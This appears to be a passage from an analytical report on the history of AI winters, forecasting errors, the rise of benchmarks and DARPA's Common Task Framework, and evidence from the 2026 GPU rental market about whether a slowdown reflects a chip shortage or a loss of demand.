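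But neither winter started this neglect. Researchers had turned away from neural networks after Minsky and Papert's 1969 book, and Rich was writing in the middle of a boom. Caution was reasonable at first, and Shannon correctly forecast in 1963 that little would come for a decade or two. The mistake was to assume that neural networks would never work because they had not yet worked on the computers of the time.

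Later forecasts suggest that researchers can be too optimistic and too pessimistic at once. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers predicted when machines would reach specific milestones. Levermore (2023) compared the predictions with events and judged that text generation and programming had advanced faster than the experts expected, while game playing and robotics had advanced more slowly. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the experts expected machines to write simple sorting programs in Python in 2026, but machines did so in 2021. The experts also expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none had done so when Asterisk published the piece.

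These errors are hard to attribute to the winters, because the survey took place four years after AlexNet, when money and attention had returned. But they do show that whether researchers expect too much or too little depends on the task, so a single verdict for a whole field can mislead.

### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

In the most recent scoring of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of forecasts against events and found that most were too low. The general public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting competitions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but were also too low, while company leaders' forecasts were slightly too high.

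Two of Todd's examples show how large the errors were. Superforecasters had expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it reached $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but predicted that AI models would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. They had reached 94 per cent by September.

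By 1973, and again by 1987, the best-known AI forecasts had proved too optimistic. Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years was six years overdue when Lighthill's report appeared. By 1987, companies had bought expert systems and learned how much they cost to run. Sponsors who wanted to cut spending could point to unfulfilled promises.

Sponsors in late 2026 would find it harder to make that case from recent results. The comparison is loose, because Todd scored short-term forecasts of revenue and test scores, while the 1972 poll asked about human-level intelligence decades away. Company leaders, who raise the money from investors, had also promised slightly too much. But most forecasters who learned from their latest errors would have lowered their next forecasts in 1973 or 1987 and raised them in late 2026. If a chip shortage then stopped progress,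 expectations would be rising at the time.

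## Surveys of papers and interviews: how research practice changed

Researchers can lower their forecasts without changing how they work. Their papers show what they tested and how, and interviews help explain why. By the 2000s, AI researchers were comparing programs on shared data and using far more statistics than they had in 1987. But most of these changes began before the market for expert systems collapsed.

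### What AI papers contained in 1990

The most detailed count covers the papers from AAAI's 1990 conference, three years into the slump. In *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Paul Cohen (1991) recorded what each paper set out to do and what evidence it gave. One person read all the papers and excluded ten that he did not understand or could not classify, leaving 150.

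Almost nine in ten papers gave an example, but only 42 per cent described any trials beyond it. Thirty per cent measured how well a program did, how many kinds of problem it could handle, or how it compared with another program. Only 17 per cent contained a hypothesis or prediction, and 16 per cent analysed their results further or reported a negative or unexpected one. Cohen did not count calculations of a program's longest possible running time as predictions, because they don't show how often the worst case occurs.

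Cohen divided nearly all the papers into two groups. The 104 model-centred papers defined a formal model or an algorithm, often illustrated with an abstract puzzle, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The 37 system-centred papers described large programs for realistic jobs that no single algorithm could do. Only eight papers combined the two approaches.

About 79 per cent of the model-centred papers included some analysis, compared with 43 per cent of the system-centred ones. But three-quarters of the model-centred papers had only abstract examples or none, so it was often unclear whether their methods would work on a real problem. Of the system-centred papers, 41 per cent had nothing beyond a single illustrative example.

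Cohen objected that a working program proves very little, since nobody had claimed that such a program could not exist. A demonstration also does not show why the program works, when it will fail or whether another design would do better. Cohen used McCarthy's old complaint about "look ma, no hands" research as a motto for this part of his argument. He preferred work like that of Steven Minton and three colleagues, who ran experiments to learn why a neural network was so good at problems with many restrictions, then used the answer to design a scheduling method for jobs such as planning space shuttle payloads.

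The percentages are rough because nobody checked whether a second reader would classify the papers the same way. Cohen also had a case to make, since he had co-written a call for better evaluation in 1988. The finding that few papers combined models and systems is safer, because a few sorting mistakes would not change it. But a survey of one conference cannot show whether the crash changed anything, and McCarthy's 1974 complaint suggests that the habits were much older.

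### Later audits of AI papers

*State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018) examined 400 papers from AAAI and IJCAI conferences between 2013 and 2016, most of them chosen at random, to see whether they gave enough detail for other researchers to reproduce the results. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) later published exact counts from this audit, and a few of them resemble Cohen's.

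| Feature | AAAI, 1990 | AAAI and IJCAI, 2013–2016 | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 42% had trials beyond an example | 81% were empirical | Partly |
| Hypothesis or prediction | 17% | 4–5% | Hardly |
| Negative results | 3% | 6% | Partly |

The apparent fall in hypotheses is probably due to a difference in method. Cohen's reader judged whether a paper contained a hypothesis, while Gundersen and Kjensmo counted only explicit mentions, which were quicker to find and left less room for dispute. A paper that predicted a result without calling it a hypothesis could count in 1990 but not in 2013. The two figures show only that hypotheses were uncommon in both periods.

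The growth in testing is more convincing, and it continued. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences, and the share labelled empirical reached 94 per cent by 2024. However, "empirical" is a looser category than trials that go beyond an example, and three of the five conferences specialise in machine learning, so the figure does not directly continue the AAAI series.

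Researchers ran more tests but did not become much more careful with statistics. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) reports a text search of all 194 papers from the 2017 ICLR machine-learning conference. About 180 had a section on experiments or evaluation, but only 22 contained any of the search terms for confidence intervals or significance tests. *NIPS* (2018), a review of papers from the 2017 NeurIPS conference, found that 91 per cent of the papers lacked an "uninformed" baseline, such as the score from always guessing the most common answer.

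Researchers had made measurement routine, but few said in advance what they expected and why, which was the habit Cohen cared about most. They usually tested whether a new method scored higher than the old ones. This practice owes much to a scheme that DARPA promoted from the late 1980s.

### How the Common Task Framework works

The Common Task Framework turns a research problem into a regular contest. In speech recognition, it works as follows:

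1. The organiser chooses a narrow task, such as transcribing spoken sentences, and gives every team the same recordings with correct transcripts.
2. Each team uses these recordings to build and train its system.
3. A referee tests every system on new recordings that the teams have not seen.
4. The referee ranks the systems by a single number, such as the share of words they got right. The teams explain their methods and come back for the next contest.

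A benchmark is the combination of task, data and score that makes such a comparison possible. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what the score measures. For a test with n examples,

measured error = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n

where each ℓ is the penalty for one answer. In the simplest case, a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, so 80 mistakes in 1,000 examples give an error of 8 per cent. This is an estimate of how often the system would be wrong on an unlimited supply of similar examples. It is a good estimate if the test examples are a random sample, if they played no part in building the system, and if there are enough of them.

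The test has to be hidden because a program could memorise the training recordings, score perfectly on them and then fail on every new sentence. The size of the test also matters. If a system's true error rate is 10 per cent and its mistakes are independent, its measured rate will typically be off by about 3 percentage points on 100 examples, but by only 0.3 points on 10,000. The smaller test could easily misrank two systems whose true error rates were 2 points apart.

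Inferring general ability from a benchmark score requires further assumptions. The best programs now correctly identify about 99.87 per cent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a collection of small images. Nobody can tell from this score alone how well the same programs would read a handwritten letter.

### Why DARPA adopted it

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) gives the fullest account of DARPA's decision. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including officials who had introduced the contests and engineers who had competed in them. They also used archives, including Edward Feigenbaum's papers at Stanford.

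In 1985 DARPA considered speech recognition a risky investment, and the programme manager Allen Sears had only a small budget for it. John Pierce, who had led the ALPAC review, had once said that the subject attracted funders much as schemes for turning water into gasoline did. Sears proposed a contest that would immediately show DARPA what it was getting for its money. The winner would receive the grant, but every team would have to share its methods.

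DARPA's existing ways of judging research were poor. Koch and Peterson quote Roland and Shiman's history of Strategic Computing, which describes an unwritten rule among researchers not to embarrass one another in front of the programme manager. Some managers lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they judged it by how nervous the speaker was and how the other researchers reacted. DARPA had set a numerical target for speech recognition in 1971, but shared data, hidden tests and regular contests were new to its programmes.

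Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987. The two entries were a rule-based system from Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon and a statistical system, called a hidden Markov model, from the research company BBN.

A hidden Markov model treats speech as coming from a chain of states that a listener cannot observe, such as the successive parts of a word. Training on recordings gives estimates of how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a particular sound. The program then looks for the words that give the highest value of

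P(words) × P(sounds | words)

This is the probability of that sequence of words multiplied by the probability of hearing those sounds if someone said them. For example, "ice cream" and "I scream" sound almost the same, but "ice cream" is far more likely after "a bowl of".

BBN's system won narrowly, which might have reflected the skill of the engineers rather than the method. DARPA invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical method won decisively. John Makhoul, who worked on BBN's system, said many linguists had dismissed the method as "dumb engineering". The contests gave funders and researchers a reason to take it seriously whether or not its supporters won the theoretical argument.

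The framework soon spread to other subjects. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) also credits Fred Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group, and describes how DARPA's money and IBM's data helped establish the method in speech recognition and machine translation. Similar contests followed in searching documents and extracting facts from text. In 1993 a US government programme introduced one for face recognition, where researchers had rarely tested their programs on the same pictures. Researchers could also work faster, because they could score a new idea every hour instead of waiting for an evaluation twice a year.

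### What researchers say they gained and lost

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They chose people from a range of specialisms, career stages and countries, and asked each to suggest others. The interviews took place between November 2022 and May 2023 and averaged about an hour. The team then sorted the answers by theme, and someone who had not been at the interview applied the final categories.

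Older academics remembered a small field where everyone knew each other. One described DARPA's early support as "patient money", because it required no work plan or promised results. Researchers impressed one another by making a computer do something for the first time. This resembles the style of research McCarthy and Cohen criticised, but some interviewees missed the willingness to take risks that went with it. They said researchers had trouble getting funding for ideas that did not score well immediately, and gave neural networks before 2011 as the main example.

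Other interviewees strongly disagreed. One said that comparing results had brought people together to exchange ideas, and another said that measurement had helped the field drop elegant methods that did not work well. The earlier system had also favoured insiders. Koch and Peterson quote Feigenbaum recalling that students of a few leading figures were "in" with ARPA and that others saw the system as highly political. According to Feigenbaum, when the agency had to show military uses for its grants in the early 1970s, its staff wrote the justifications themselves and added them to Stanford's proposals.

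A contest gave outsiders a better chance because the referee scored everyone the same way. The long-term funding had gone mainly to a few laboratories, so people who had trained there probably felt its loss most. They are also more likely to be remembered and interviewed, as with the memoirs of the 1970s.

The two interview studies differ on when the change happened. Koch and Peterson trace it to DARPA's contests in the late 1980s. Many researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s. One blamed Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted measurements every year. Both dates may be right, since a method can take a decade to spread from one programme to a whole field. But if the strictest demands came only in 2001, the 1987 slump is a weak explanation for them.

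The interviews are limited as evidence. Many of the founders of symbolic AI had died before Koch and Peterson began, so the interviews rely on the founders' students. The officials who started the contests also had reason to remember them as a turning point. Koch and Peterson checked some of what they heard against 90,000 papers, but these date from 1993 to 2018, so they cannot show how research changed in the first years after the crash.

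### A wider range of methods

As interest in expert systems declined, several other approaches became more common. The most influential was the use of probability. Early symbolic programs treated statements as either true or false. Some expert systems attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions, but calculated it with fairly arbitrary rules.

Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks gave researchers a consistent way to calculate how confident to be in a conclusion. Suppose one machine in 100 has a fault, and a warning light comes on in 90 per cent of faulty machines and 5 per cent of sound ones. Among 10,000 machines, the light comes on in 90 faulty ones and 495 sound ones. A machine with its light on therefore has only about a 15 per cent chance of being faulty.

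A Bayesian network links many facts and records only which others directly affect each one. Ten yes-or-no facts can occur in 1,024 combinations, but if each depends directly on at most two others, the network needs no more than 40 probabilities. When new evidence arrives, the program updates the probabilities of the facts connected to it.

According to Communications of the ACM, researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps took up probability within a few years of Pearl's 1988 book. A 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave it special attention and soon became the standard text for undergraduates.

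Rodney Brooks of MIT took a different direction with behaviour-based robots. Shakey, a robot SRI built in the 1960s, turned its sensor readings into a model of the room, planned a series of actions and tried to carry them out. Brooks pointed out that insects move well with tiny brains, and argued that robots should react directly to their surroundings. By the early 2000s, iRobot, which he had founded with his students, had put millions of robot vacuum cleaners into homes. Another fashion, "artificial life", which studied programs that copied themselves and evolved, attracted much interest in the early 1990s but never became a lasting discipline.

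Neural network research survived mostly outside the leading AI laboratories. David Rumelhart, who co-wrote the 1986 article on back-propagation, was a psychologist, and many other specialists worked in engineering departments. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' work on missile defence. Other groups formed around Yann LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano. These researchers did not depend on the leading symbolic AI laboratories, so they could continue when those laboratories had no interest in their work.

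### Whether the winter caused these changes

Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that loss of faith in the old approaches made room for new ones. This is plausible, but the new approaches already existed before the crash.

| Change | Work before the crash | Wider use |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical speech recognition | IBM's research from the 1970s | DARPA contests from 1987; home computers by the late 1990s |
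| Tests on shared data | A 1959 thesis on reading handwriting; Sears's proposal of 1985 | Speech from 1987; face recognition from 1993 |
| Bayesian networks | Pearl's research from the mid-1980s | Standard textbook in 1995 |
| Multi-layer neural networks | The back-propagation article of 1986 | Cheque-reading machines in 1996; image recognition from 2012 |

IBM's speech recognition work is the clearest case of research practice changing without a winter to prompt it. The company took up the work because it wanted new uses for its mainframes, which were losing customers to smaller machines. Jelinek's group relied on examples of language instead of linguists' rules, and Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. By 1984, while expert systems were still booming, the system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000.

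The AI winter also explains DARPA's contests less well than Koch and Peterson suggest when they write that the collapse of symbolic AI allowed the agency to experiment with a new kind of evaluation. Sears proposed the contests in 1985, and federal spending on AI more than doubled between 1984 and 1988. The distrust that Sears had to overcome was specific to speech and language research and went back to the 1960s.

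The slump may still have helped the new methods spread. When Jacob Schwartz cut DARPA's spending on expert systems after 1987, he gave more to speech recognition because its progress was measurable. Researchers who wanted grants would then have had a reason to choose work with measurable progress. This is the best evidence that the winter affected research practice, though it shows only that sponsors chose among existing methods, not that the winter led to new ones.

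Cheaper compute and more data explain the timing better. IBM's 1984 system needed a mainframe to work overnight on each sentence. IBM trained it on 100 million words of legal documents from its defence against an antitrust case, which its staff had already made computer-readable. Few other groups had anything similar. As processors and storage became cheaper and researchers assembled public collections of text, other laboratories could use the same methods. By about 1992, statistical techniques were displacing handwritten rules in programs that analysed grammar.

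After the earlier funding cuts and disappointments of the 1970s, companies and sponsors turned to expert systems, although researchers had known about hidden Markov models since the 1960s. Disappointment was therefore not enough to bring in statistical methods. Makhoul blamed the long delay on a lack of computing power and digital data. His explanation fits both periods, though they also differed in other ways.

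Neural networks lost ground again in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when jobs and money were returning to AI. According to Koch and Peterson, training them was slow and often failed to find a good solution, while newer statistical methods were easier to use and came with mathematical guarantees. Neural networks took over after 2012, once researchers had graphics chips and very large collections of labelled images.

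The field's growth may also have caused the move to benchmarks. Gururaja and colleagues report that the main society for computational linguistics had 715 different authors at its conferences and in its journals in 1980, and 17,829 in 2022. Some of their interviewees thought benchmarks became necessary once researchers could no longer judge work through personal contacts. Biologists had not been through an AI winter, but they started a similar contest for predicting protein shapes in 1994. The winter probably hastened the decline of rule-based research, but AI would very likely have moved towards statistics and shared tests without it.

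### Whether benchmarks later narrowed the field

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks eventually produced a "monoculture" of ever-larger neural networks. After 2013, publications on these networks rose steeply while publications on other machine-learning methods stayed roughly level, so the other methods' share of the field shrank. When a paper's acceptance depends on beating the best score, the safest choice is to slightly improve the method that already holds it. In a later version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, they describe a "symbiosis" in which large networks did best on accuracy and, because people found them hard to understand, became harder to judge on anything else.

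But researchers used benchmarks for more than twenty years before this happened. During the 1990s and 2000s, they compared Bayesian networks, decision trees and several other methods on them, and each method was popular for a time. Journals also asked for more than accuracy. Machine learning papers often included a graph of how accuracy rose with the number of training examples, which favoured methods that could learn from little data. Researchers can therefore rely on benchmarks and still use a variety of methods, at least while no method is far ahead.

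Some recent criticism repeats this evidence instead of adding to it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, relies on Koch and Peterson for its account of how other methods faded. *Position* (2026) also cites them to argue that researchers should value ideas above small gains in score. It cites other studies in which the ranking of methods depended on the choice of test, or in which chance differences between training runs were larger than the reported improvement.

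*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares word frequencies in pairs of papers published between 2015 and 2025. Computer science papers became more alike at an almost constant rate, while the similarity of physics and mathematics papers hardly changed. Chatbots cannot have started the trend, which began years before they became popular. It fits the idea of a monoculture, but the data cover all of computer science and start after neural networks had taken over. The data also cannot separate the effect of benchmarks from the effect of many people moving to a successful subject.

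Benchmarks have become a larger part of research. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that papers presenting datasets or benchmarks rose from 10 per cent of the total in 2022 to 18 per cent in 2025, though the 2025 figures are incomplete. Many of these papers concern language models and complex reasoning. A few countries produce most benchmarks, so the increase may not bring more variety. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) gives a Gini coefficient of 0.889 for benchmarks by country, on a scale where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one country produces everything. Relying on a few widely used tests makes results easier to compare, but gives the makers of those tests more influence over what other researchers work on.

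The purpose of benchmarks has changed as well. DARPA's contests measured performance on narrow tasks that somebody wanted a computer to do. Raji and colleagues object to later tests in which a particular collection of images or questions is treated as a measure of general vision or language understanding. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) is harsher about the benchmarks that AI developers highlight. It finds that many are presented as tests of broad knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics, and it concludes that they serve marketing more than measurement. If this is right, sponsors have lost part of what Sears wanted, a score that researchers could not explain away.

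The main argument for benchmarks is that they have produced results. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt accepts most of the criticism, including the charge that benchmarks favour large technology companies, but points out that they have driven progress very successfully. The revival of neural networks supports his point. Some of the researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues blamed benchmarks for holding back neural networks, but a benchmark contest in 2012 convinced most of the field to adopt neural networks.

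Researchers also share more of their code and data. Coakley and colleagues found that 11 per cent of empirical papers had both open code and open data in 2014, compared with 64 per cent in 2024. They estimate that the proportion of reproducible papers rose from 28 to 64 per cent, but the success rates behind this estimate come from attempts to repeat just 22 papers. Conferences introduced checklists to encourage better documentation, but most of the improvement had begun before then, just as the statistical methods had begun before the winter.

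Scarce compute may also have helped preserve the variety of methods in the 1990s. Koch and Peterson note that most methods were reasonably competitive then because data and computing power were limited. A chip shortage now might not restore that variety, because developers would still have vastly more compute than anyone had in the 1990s. But researchers would find it harder to improve a score simply by training a larger network, which has been the safest strategy in AI research since 2012.

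## Market evidence: how to tell a shortage from a loss of demand

Either a shortage or a loss of demand can lead people to buy or build less AI, so the decline alone is not enough to identify the cause. Prices help distinguish the two because they usually rise in a shortage and fall when demand drops.

### An illustrative market

Suppose developers buy computing time from data centres. In this invented example, Q is the number of units sold and P is the price of each. Demand is P = 200 − Q, so the first unit is worth almost 200 to its buyer and each further unit is worth 1 less. Supply is P = Q, so sellers provide more only at a higher price. Supply and demand meet where 200 − Q = Q, so 100 units sell at a price of 100 each.

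If buyers find AI less useful than they had hoped, and each unit is worth 80 less to them, demand becomes P = 120 − Q and 60 units sell at 60 each. If instead buyers want AI as much as ever, but scarce chips add 80 to the cost of each unit, supply becomes P = 80 + Q and 60 units sell at 140 each.

| Event | Price | Units sold | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Demand falls | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
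| Supply shrinks | 140 | 60 | 8,400 |
| Supply then recovers | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Demand falls while supply is still short | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |

Output falls by 40 per cent, to 60 units, in both slowdowns, but a sponsor should draw opposite conclusions from the two prices. The market price is what the last unit sold is worth to its buyer. In the shortage, the 60th unit is still worth 140, as it was before the slowdown, so the sponsor has learned only that the technology is hard to get. After the loss of demand, the same unit is worth 60. In total, the 60 units are worth 10,200 to their buyers in the shortage and 5,400 after the loss of demand.

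Total spending is a less reliable sign. If buyers found it harder to go without, demand might be P = 300 − 2Q, which also gives initial sales of 100 units at a price of 100. The same shortage would then reduce sales to about 73 units and raise the price to about 153, so total spending would rise from 10,000 to about 11,200.

The last two rows of the table are the hardest to tell apart. In both, the price falls from its shortage level of 140 to 100. Sales rise from 60 to 100 if supply has recovered, but fall to 20 if buyers have lost interest. Anyone who sees a price fall after a shortage therefore needs sales figures to tell which has happened.

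Sellers may also hold their prices down. If they kept the price at 100 during the shortage, they would offer only 20 units when buyers wanted 100 units, and the shortage would show up as a waiting list.

### The Lisp machine market

Sales of Lisp machines are a poor test of demand for AI, because customers could run the same kinds of programs on cheaper workstations. A better test is the whole market for computers that could run AI programs.

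In that market, hardware prices were falling because supply had improved. If companies had still valued expert systems as highly, cheaper hardware should have led them to run more, but most gave them up. When an input gets cheaper and people still use less of the product, that is strong evidence of a loss of demand. Some rule-based software survived inside other products, but there was no shortage of computers to run expert systems.

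AI specialists were in short supply in the 1980s, but the shortage was a poor guide to how long demand would last. In articles from 1985 and 1986, Senator finds the assumption that AI scientists were scarce enough to choose among many sponsors. Senator adds that this assumption may have helped in the short term but probably put off future sponsors. Within a few years, companies were closing the projects that had needed these specialists.

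### Nvidia's $100 billion gap

Nvidia is the main seller of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that most AI runs on. In late August 2026 its finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia's revenue doubling the next year. Nvidia expected growth of only about 70 per cent because its suppliers could not meet demand.

*What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) puts the unmet demand at more than $100 billion. Analysts expected Nvidia's revenue for the financial year then under way to be about $411 billion. Revenue would reach $822 billion the next year if it doubled and $699 billion if it grew by 70 per cent, a difference of $123 billion.

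Prices and waiting times were both consistent with a shortage. Firms that install Nvidia's systems told Martin that some orders took up to a year and that system prices were rising fast. Memory chips were the tightest constraint, and their prices had risen more than Nvidia expected. Nvidia's sales had still doubled in a year, so the shortage was holding growth below what customers said they wanted, rather than causing a decline like the 40 per cent fall in the example.

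Nvidia's next results were stronger still, with revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, up 20 per cent from the previous quarter and 103 per cent from a year earlier. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that the company also raised its growth forecast for the following financial year to 75 per cent. If demand would still double, the gap would shrink to about $103 billion on the August base.

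These results are weaker evidence of current demand than they seem. A company with a long waiting list sells everything it can make, so its revenue measures production until the list runs out. Demand could fall several months before the accounts showed it. Nvidia has also used its own money to help AI laboratories and other large buyers make purchases, according to Martin, so some of the demand may depend on its willingness to finance it. One of the installers said orders were "nonstop" even without such help, though installers also profit from the boom.

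### Why orders can exceed needs

The forecast of doubled revenue came from what customers told Nvidia they would want, and in a shortage customers have a reason to ask for too much. Suppose ten developers each need 10 units, but the supplier has only 60 and divides them in proportion to orders. If everyone orders 10, everyone gets 6. A developer who orders 20 while the others order 10 gets almost 11. Once the others also order 20, total orders reach 200 and everyone gets 6 again.

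The supplier now has orders for 200 units, but customers need only 100. If production rises to 100, each developer gets the 10 units it needed and cancels the rest. Orders halve, although nobody wants less computing. A supplier that had expanded to make 200 would have a large unsold stock.

Something like this happened to makers of internet equipment in 2000 and 2001. Customers who feared shortages had ordered more than they needed, some of them from several suppliers at once. When those orders disappeared, Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory. Investors had also lost faith in many internet companies by then, so real demand fell along with the inflated orders, even though the internet itself kept growing.

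The AI market of 2026 shows hints of excess orders. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who think some AI start-ups committed to more servers than they can use. Start-ups in that position cannot simply cancel their contracts, so they rent out their spare servers and compete with the firms that rent out new GPUs. Forss (2026) argues more generally in *The AI infrastructure paradox* that announced demand is a poor guide to durable investment.

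Some demand can also disappear quickly. According to Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, SpaceX, which runs large AI data centres, rents GPUs to Anthropic and Google on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Orders that customers can cancel this quickly are weak support for building a factory, which takes years.

### The fall in rents in November 2026

GPU rents are more useful than orders because they are the prices customers agree to pay. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus that was testing the belief that demand for Nvidia's chips was insatiable.

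The clearest case was SpaceX, which cut its hourly price for each GPU in its smaller clusters of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's current main generation, from about $15 to between $10 and $12. Parekh notes that the new rate is close to what large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying, so the cut mostly removed the premium smaller customers had paid for scarce chips.

Three firms that track chip rents report different results, partly because they measure different periods and contracts. The B200 and B300 are Blackwell chips, the GB300 combines the B300 with Nvidia's general-purpose processor, and the H200 is older. Silicon Data's figures appear in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news item of 4 December. SemiAnalysis's figures appear in 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), also in Chinese. Parekh gives Ornn's figures.

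| Chip and contract | Change in rent | Period | Tracked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, immediate use | +28% | May to November | Silicon Data |
| B200, 12 months | +22% | May to November | Silicon Data |
| B200, 24 months | +14% | May to November | Silicon Data |
| B200, recent deals | −9% | Since early November | Ornn |
| B300, recent deals | −24% | Since mid-October | Ornn |
| B300 and GB300, contracts | −10% | November | SemiAnalysis |

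Rental prices for the B200 chip had dropped from a peak but were still well above their level in May. They had risen more for immediate use than for two-year contracts, which suggests that customers were paying extra to avoid waiting and expected chips to become easier to get.

Prices for some multi-year leases of Nvidia chips then fell by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks, according to *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), the Chinese news agency 财联社's account of reporting by The Information. Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, had signed leases of three to five years at 20 per cent below the October average.

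SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply. For most of 2026, large AI laboratories and cloud companies had taken nearly all new capacity on contracts of up to five years, because they could borrow more easily than smaller firms. So few short contracts were left that their prices had become unreliable. Now several suppliers are bringing new capacity to that market:

- Nvidia and its partners are adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly for contracts of one to three years.
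- SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity for short-term rent.
- About 300 megawatts need new tenants after a US rule restricted foreign customers.

The US rule stops Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centres in Southeast Asia. This is a loss of demand, but the law excluded these buyers, so their departure is not evidence that AI disappointed them.

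According to 财联社, The Information also attributes weaker demand for chips to higher financing costs and delays in building data centres. A developer with nowhere to install a GPU will not rent or buy one, even if it wants to train a model. Unsold servers can therefore result from a shortage of buildings or electricity. Higher financing costs are harder to interpret, because lenders may be charging more for unrelated reasons or because they have begun to doubt that AI companies can repay them.

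Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, disputes that the market as a whole is weakening. *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his claim that rents are falling for groups of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer but rising for some larger, tightly connected clusters. Training a large model requires thousands of GPUs to exchange results constantly, so a customer can't replace one big cluster with many small ones. The explanation makes sense, but Musk has an interest in keeping rents high because SpaceX collects them. Better evidence is that SpaceX was also trying to rent GPUs to run its chatbot, Grok, and wanted only chips that were already switched on, which suggests it didn't believe GPUs were in surplus.

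Parekh also reports that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering the chips to others at about $5 an hour, compared with a market rate of $6.53. Anthropic may need less computing, or it may be moving to newer chips that do more work for the money, as AI researchers did when they gave up Lisp machines. The rent for one model of chip is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

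As in the earlier example, the quantity rented would show whether late 2026 is a recovery in supply or a fall in demand during a shortage. SemiAnalysis reports that more deals went through as prices fell, which fits a recovery. Supply also appears to be growing: JPMorgan's June estimate, quoted by Parekh, is that shipments of new AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. But the unsold servers and the start-ups with spare capacity suggest a fall in demand. Nobody has published the most useful number, the total GPU hours that customers rented each month.

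The value of the chips also depends on what people will pay for the AI that runs on them. Parekh compares a 48 per cent rise in B200 rents since late August with a 49 per cent fall in what Anthropic charges per token, the small unit of text used for billing. Both can happen at once if cheaper AI makes people use much more of it. But competition or more efficient models can also lower token prices, and the comparison leaves out how many tokens Anthropic sold. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which grew faster than superforecasters had expected, is firmer evidence that people outside the industry are paying. Senator cites an MIT project's much gloomier estimate that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI trials were failing, but that estimate predates most of the revenue.

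On balance, rents seem to have fallen because the shortage eased for smaller customers. The strong demand of August 2026 was probably real, though smaller than the orders suggested. If rents fall for a few more months and the hours rented don't grow, there would be good reason to change that view.

### When weak hardware makes good ideas look bad

Prices show what buyers think a technology is worth, but buyers can be wrong, partly because they judge it on the computers they have. The computer scientist Sara Hooker named this problem in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

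Neural networks are Hooker's main example of an idea that succeeded after decades of losing out to others. They work mainly by multiplying large tables of numbers, which ordinary processors did slowly. GPUs, designed for video game graphics, happened to do it fast. Hooker cites a Google experiment that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A later team did the same job with two ordinary cores and four GPUs. The idea had hardly changed, but a university laboratory could now obtain the hardware to run it.

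Hans Moravec had made a related argument in 1976, as a student at Stanford, in the essay *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*. He thought computers were about a million times too weak for human-like intelligence, and that the lack of power was distorting research by making some problems look far harder than they were. The essay compared AI to flight, where no aircraft can take off below a certain engine power, but even a clumsy design can fly with much more.

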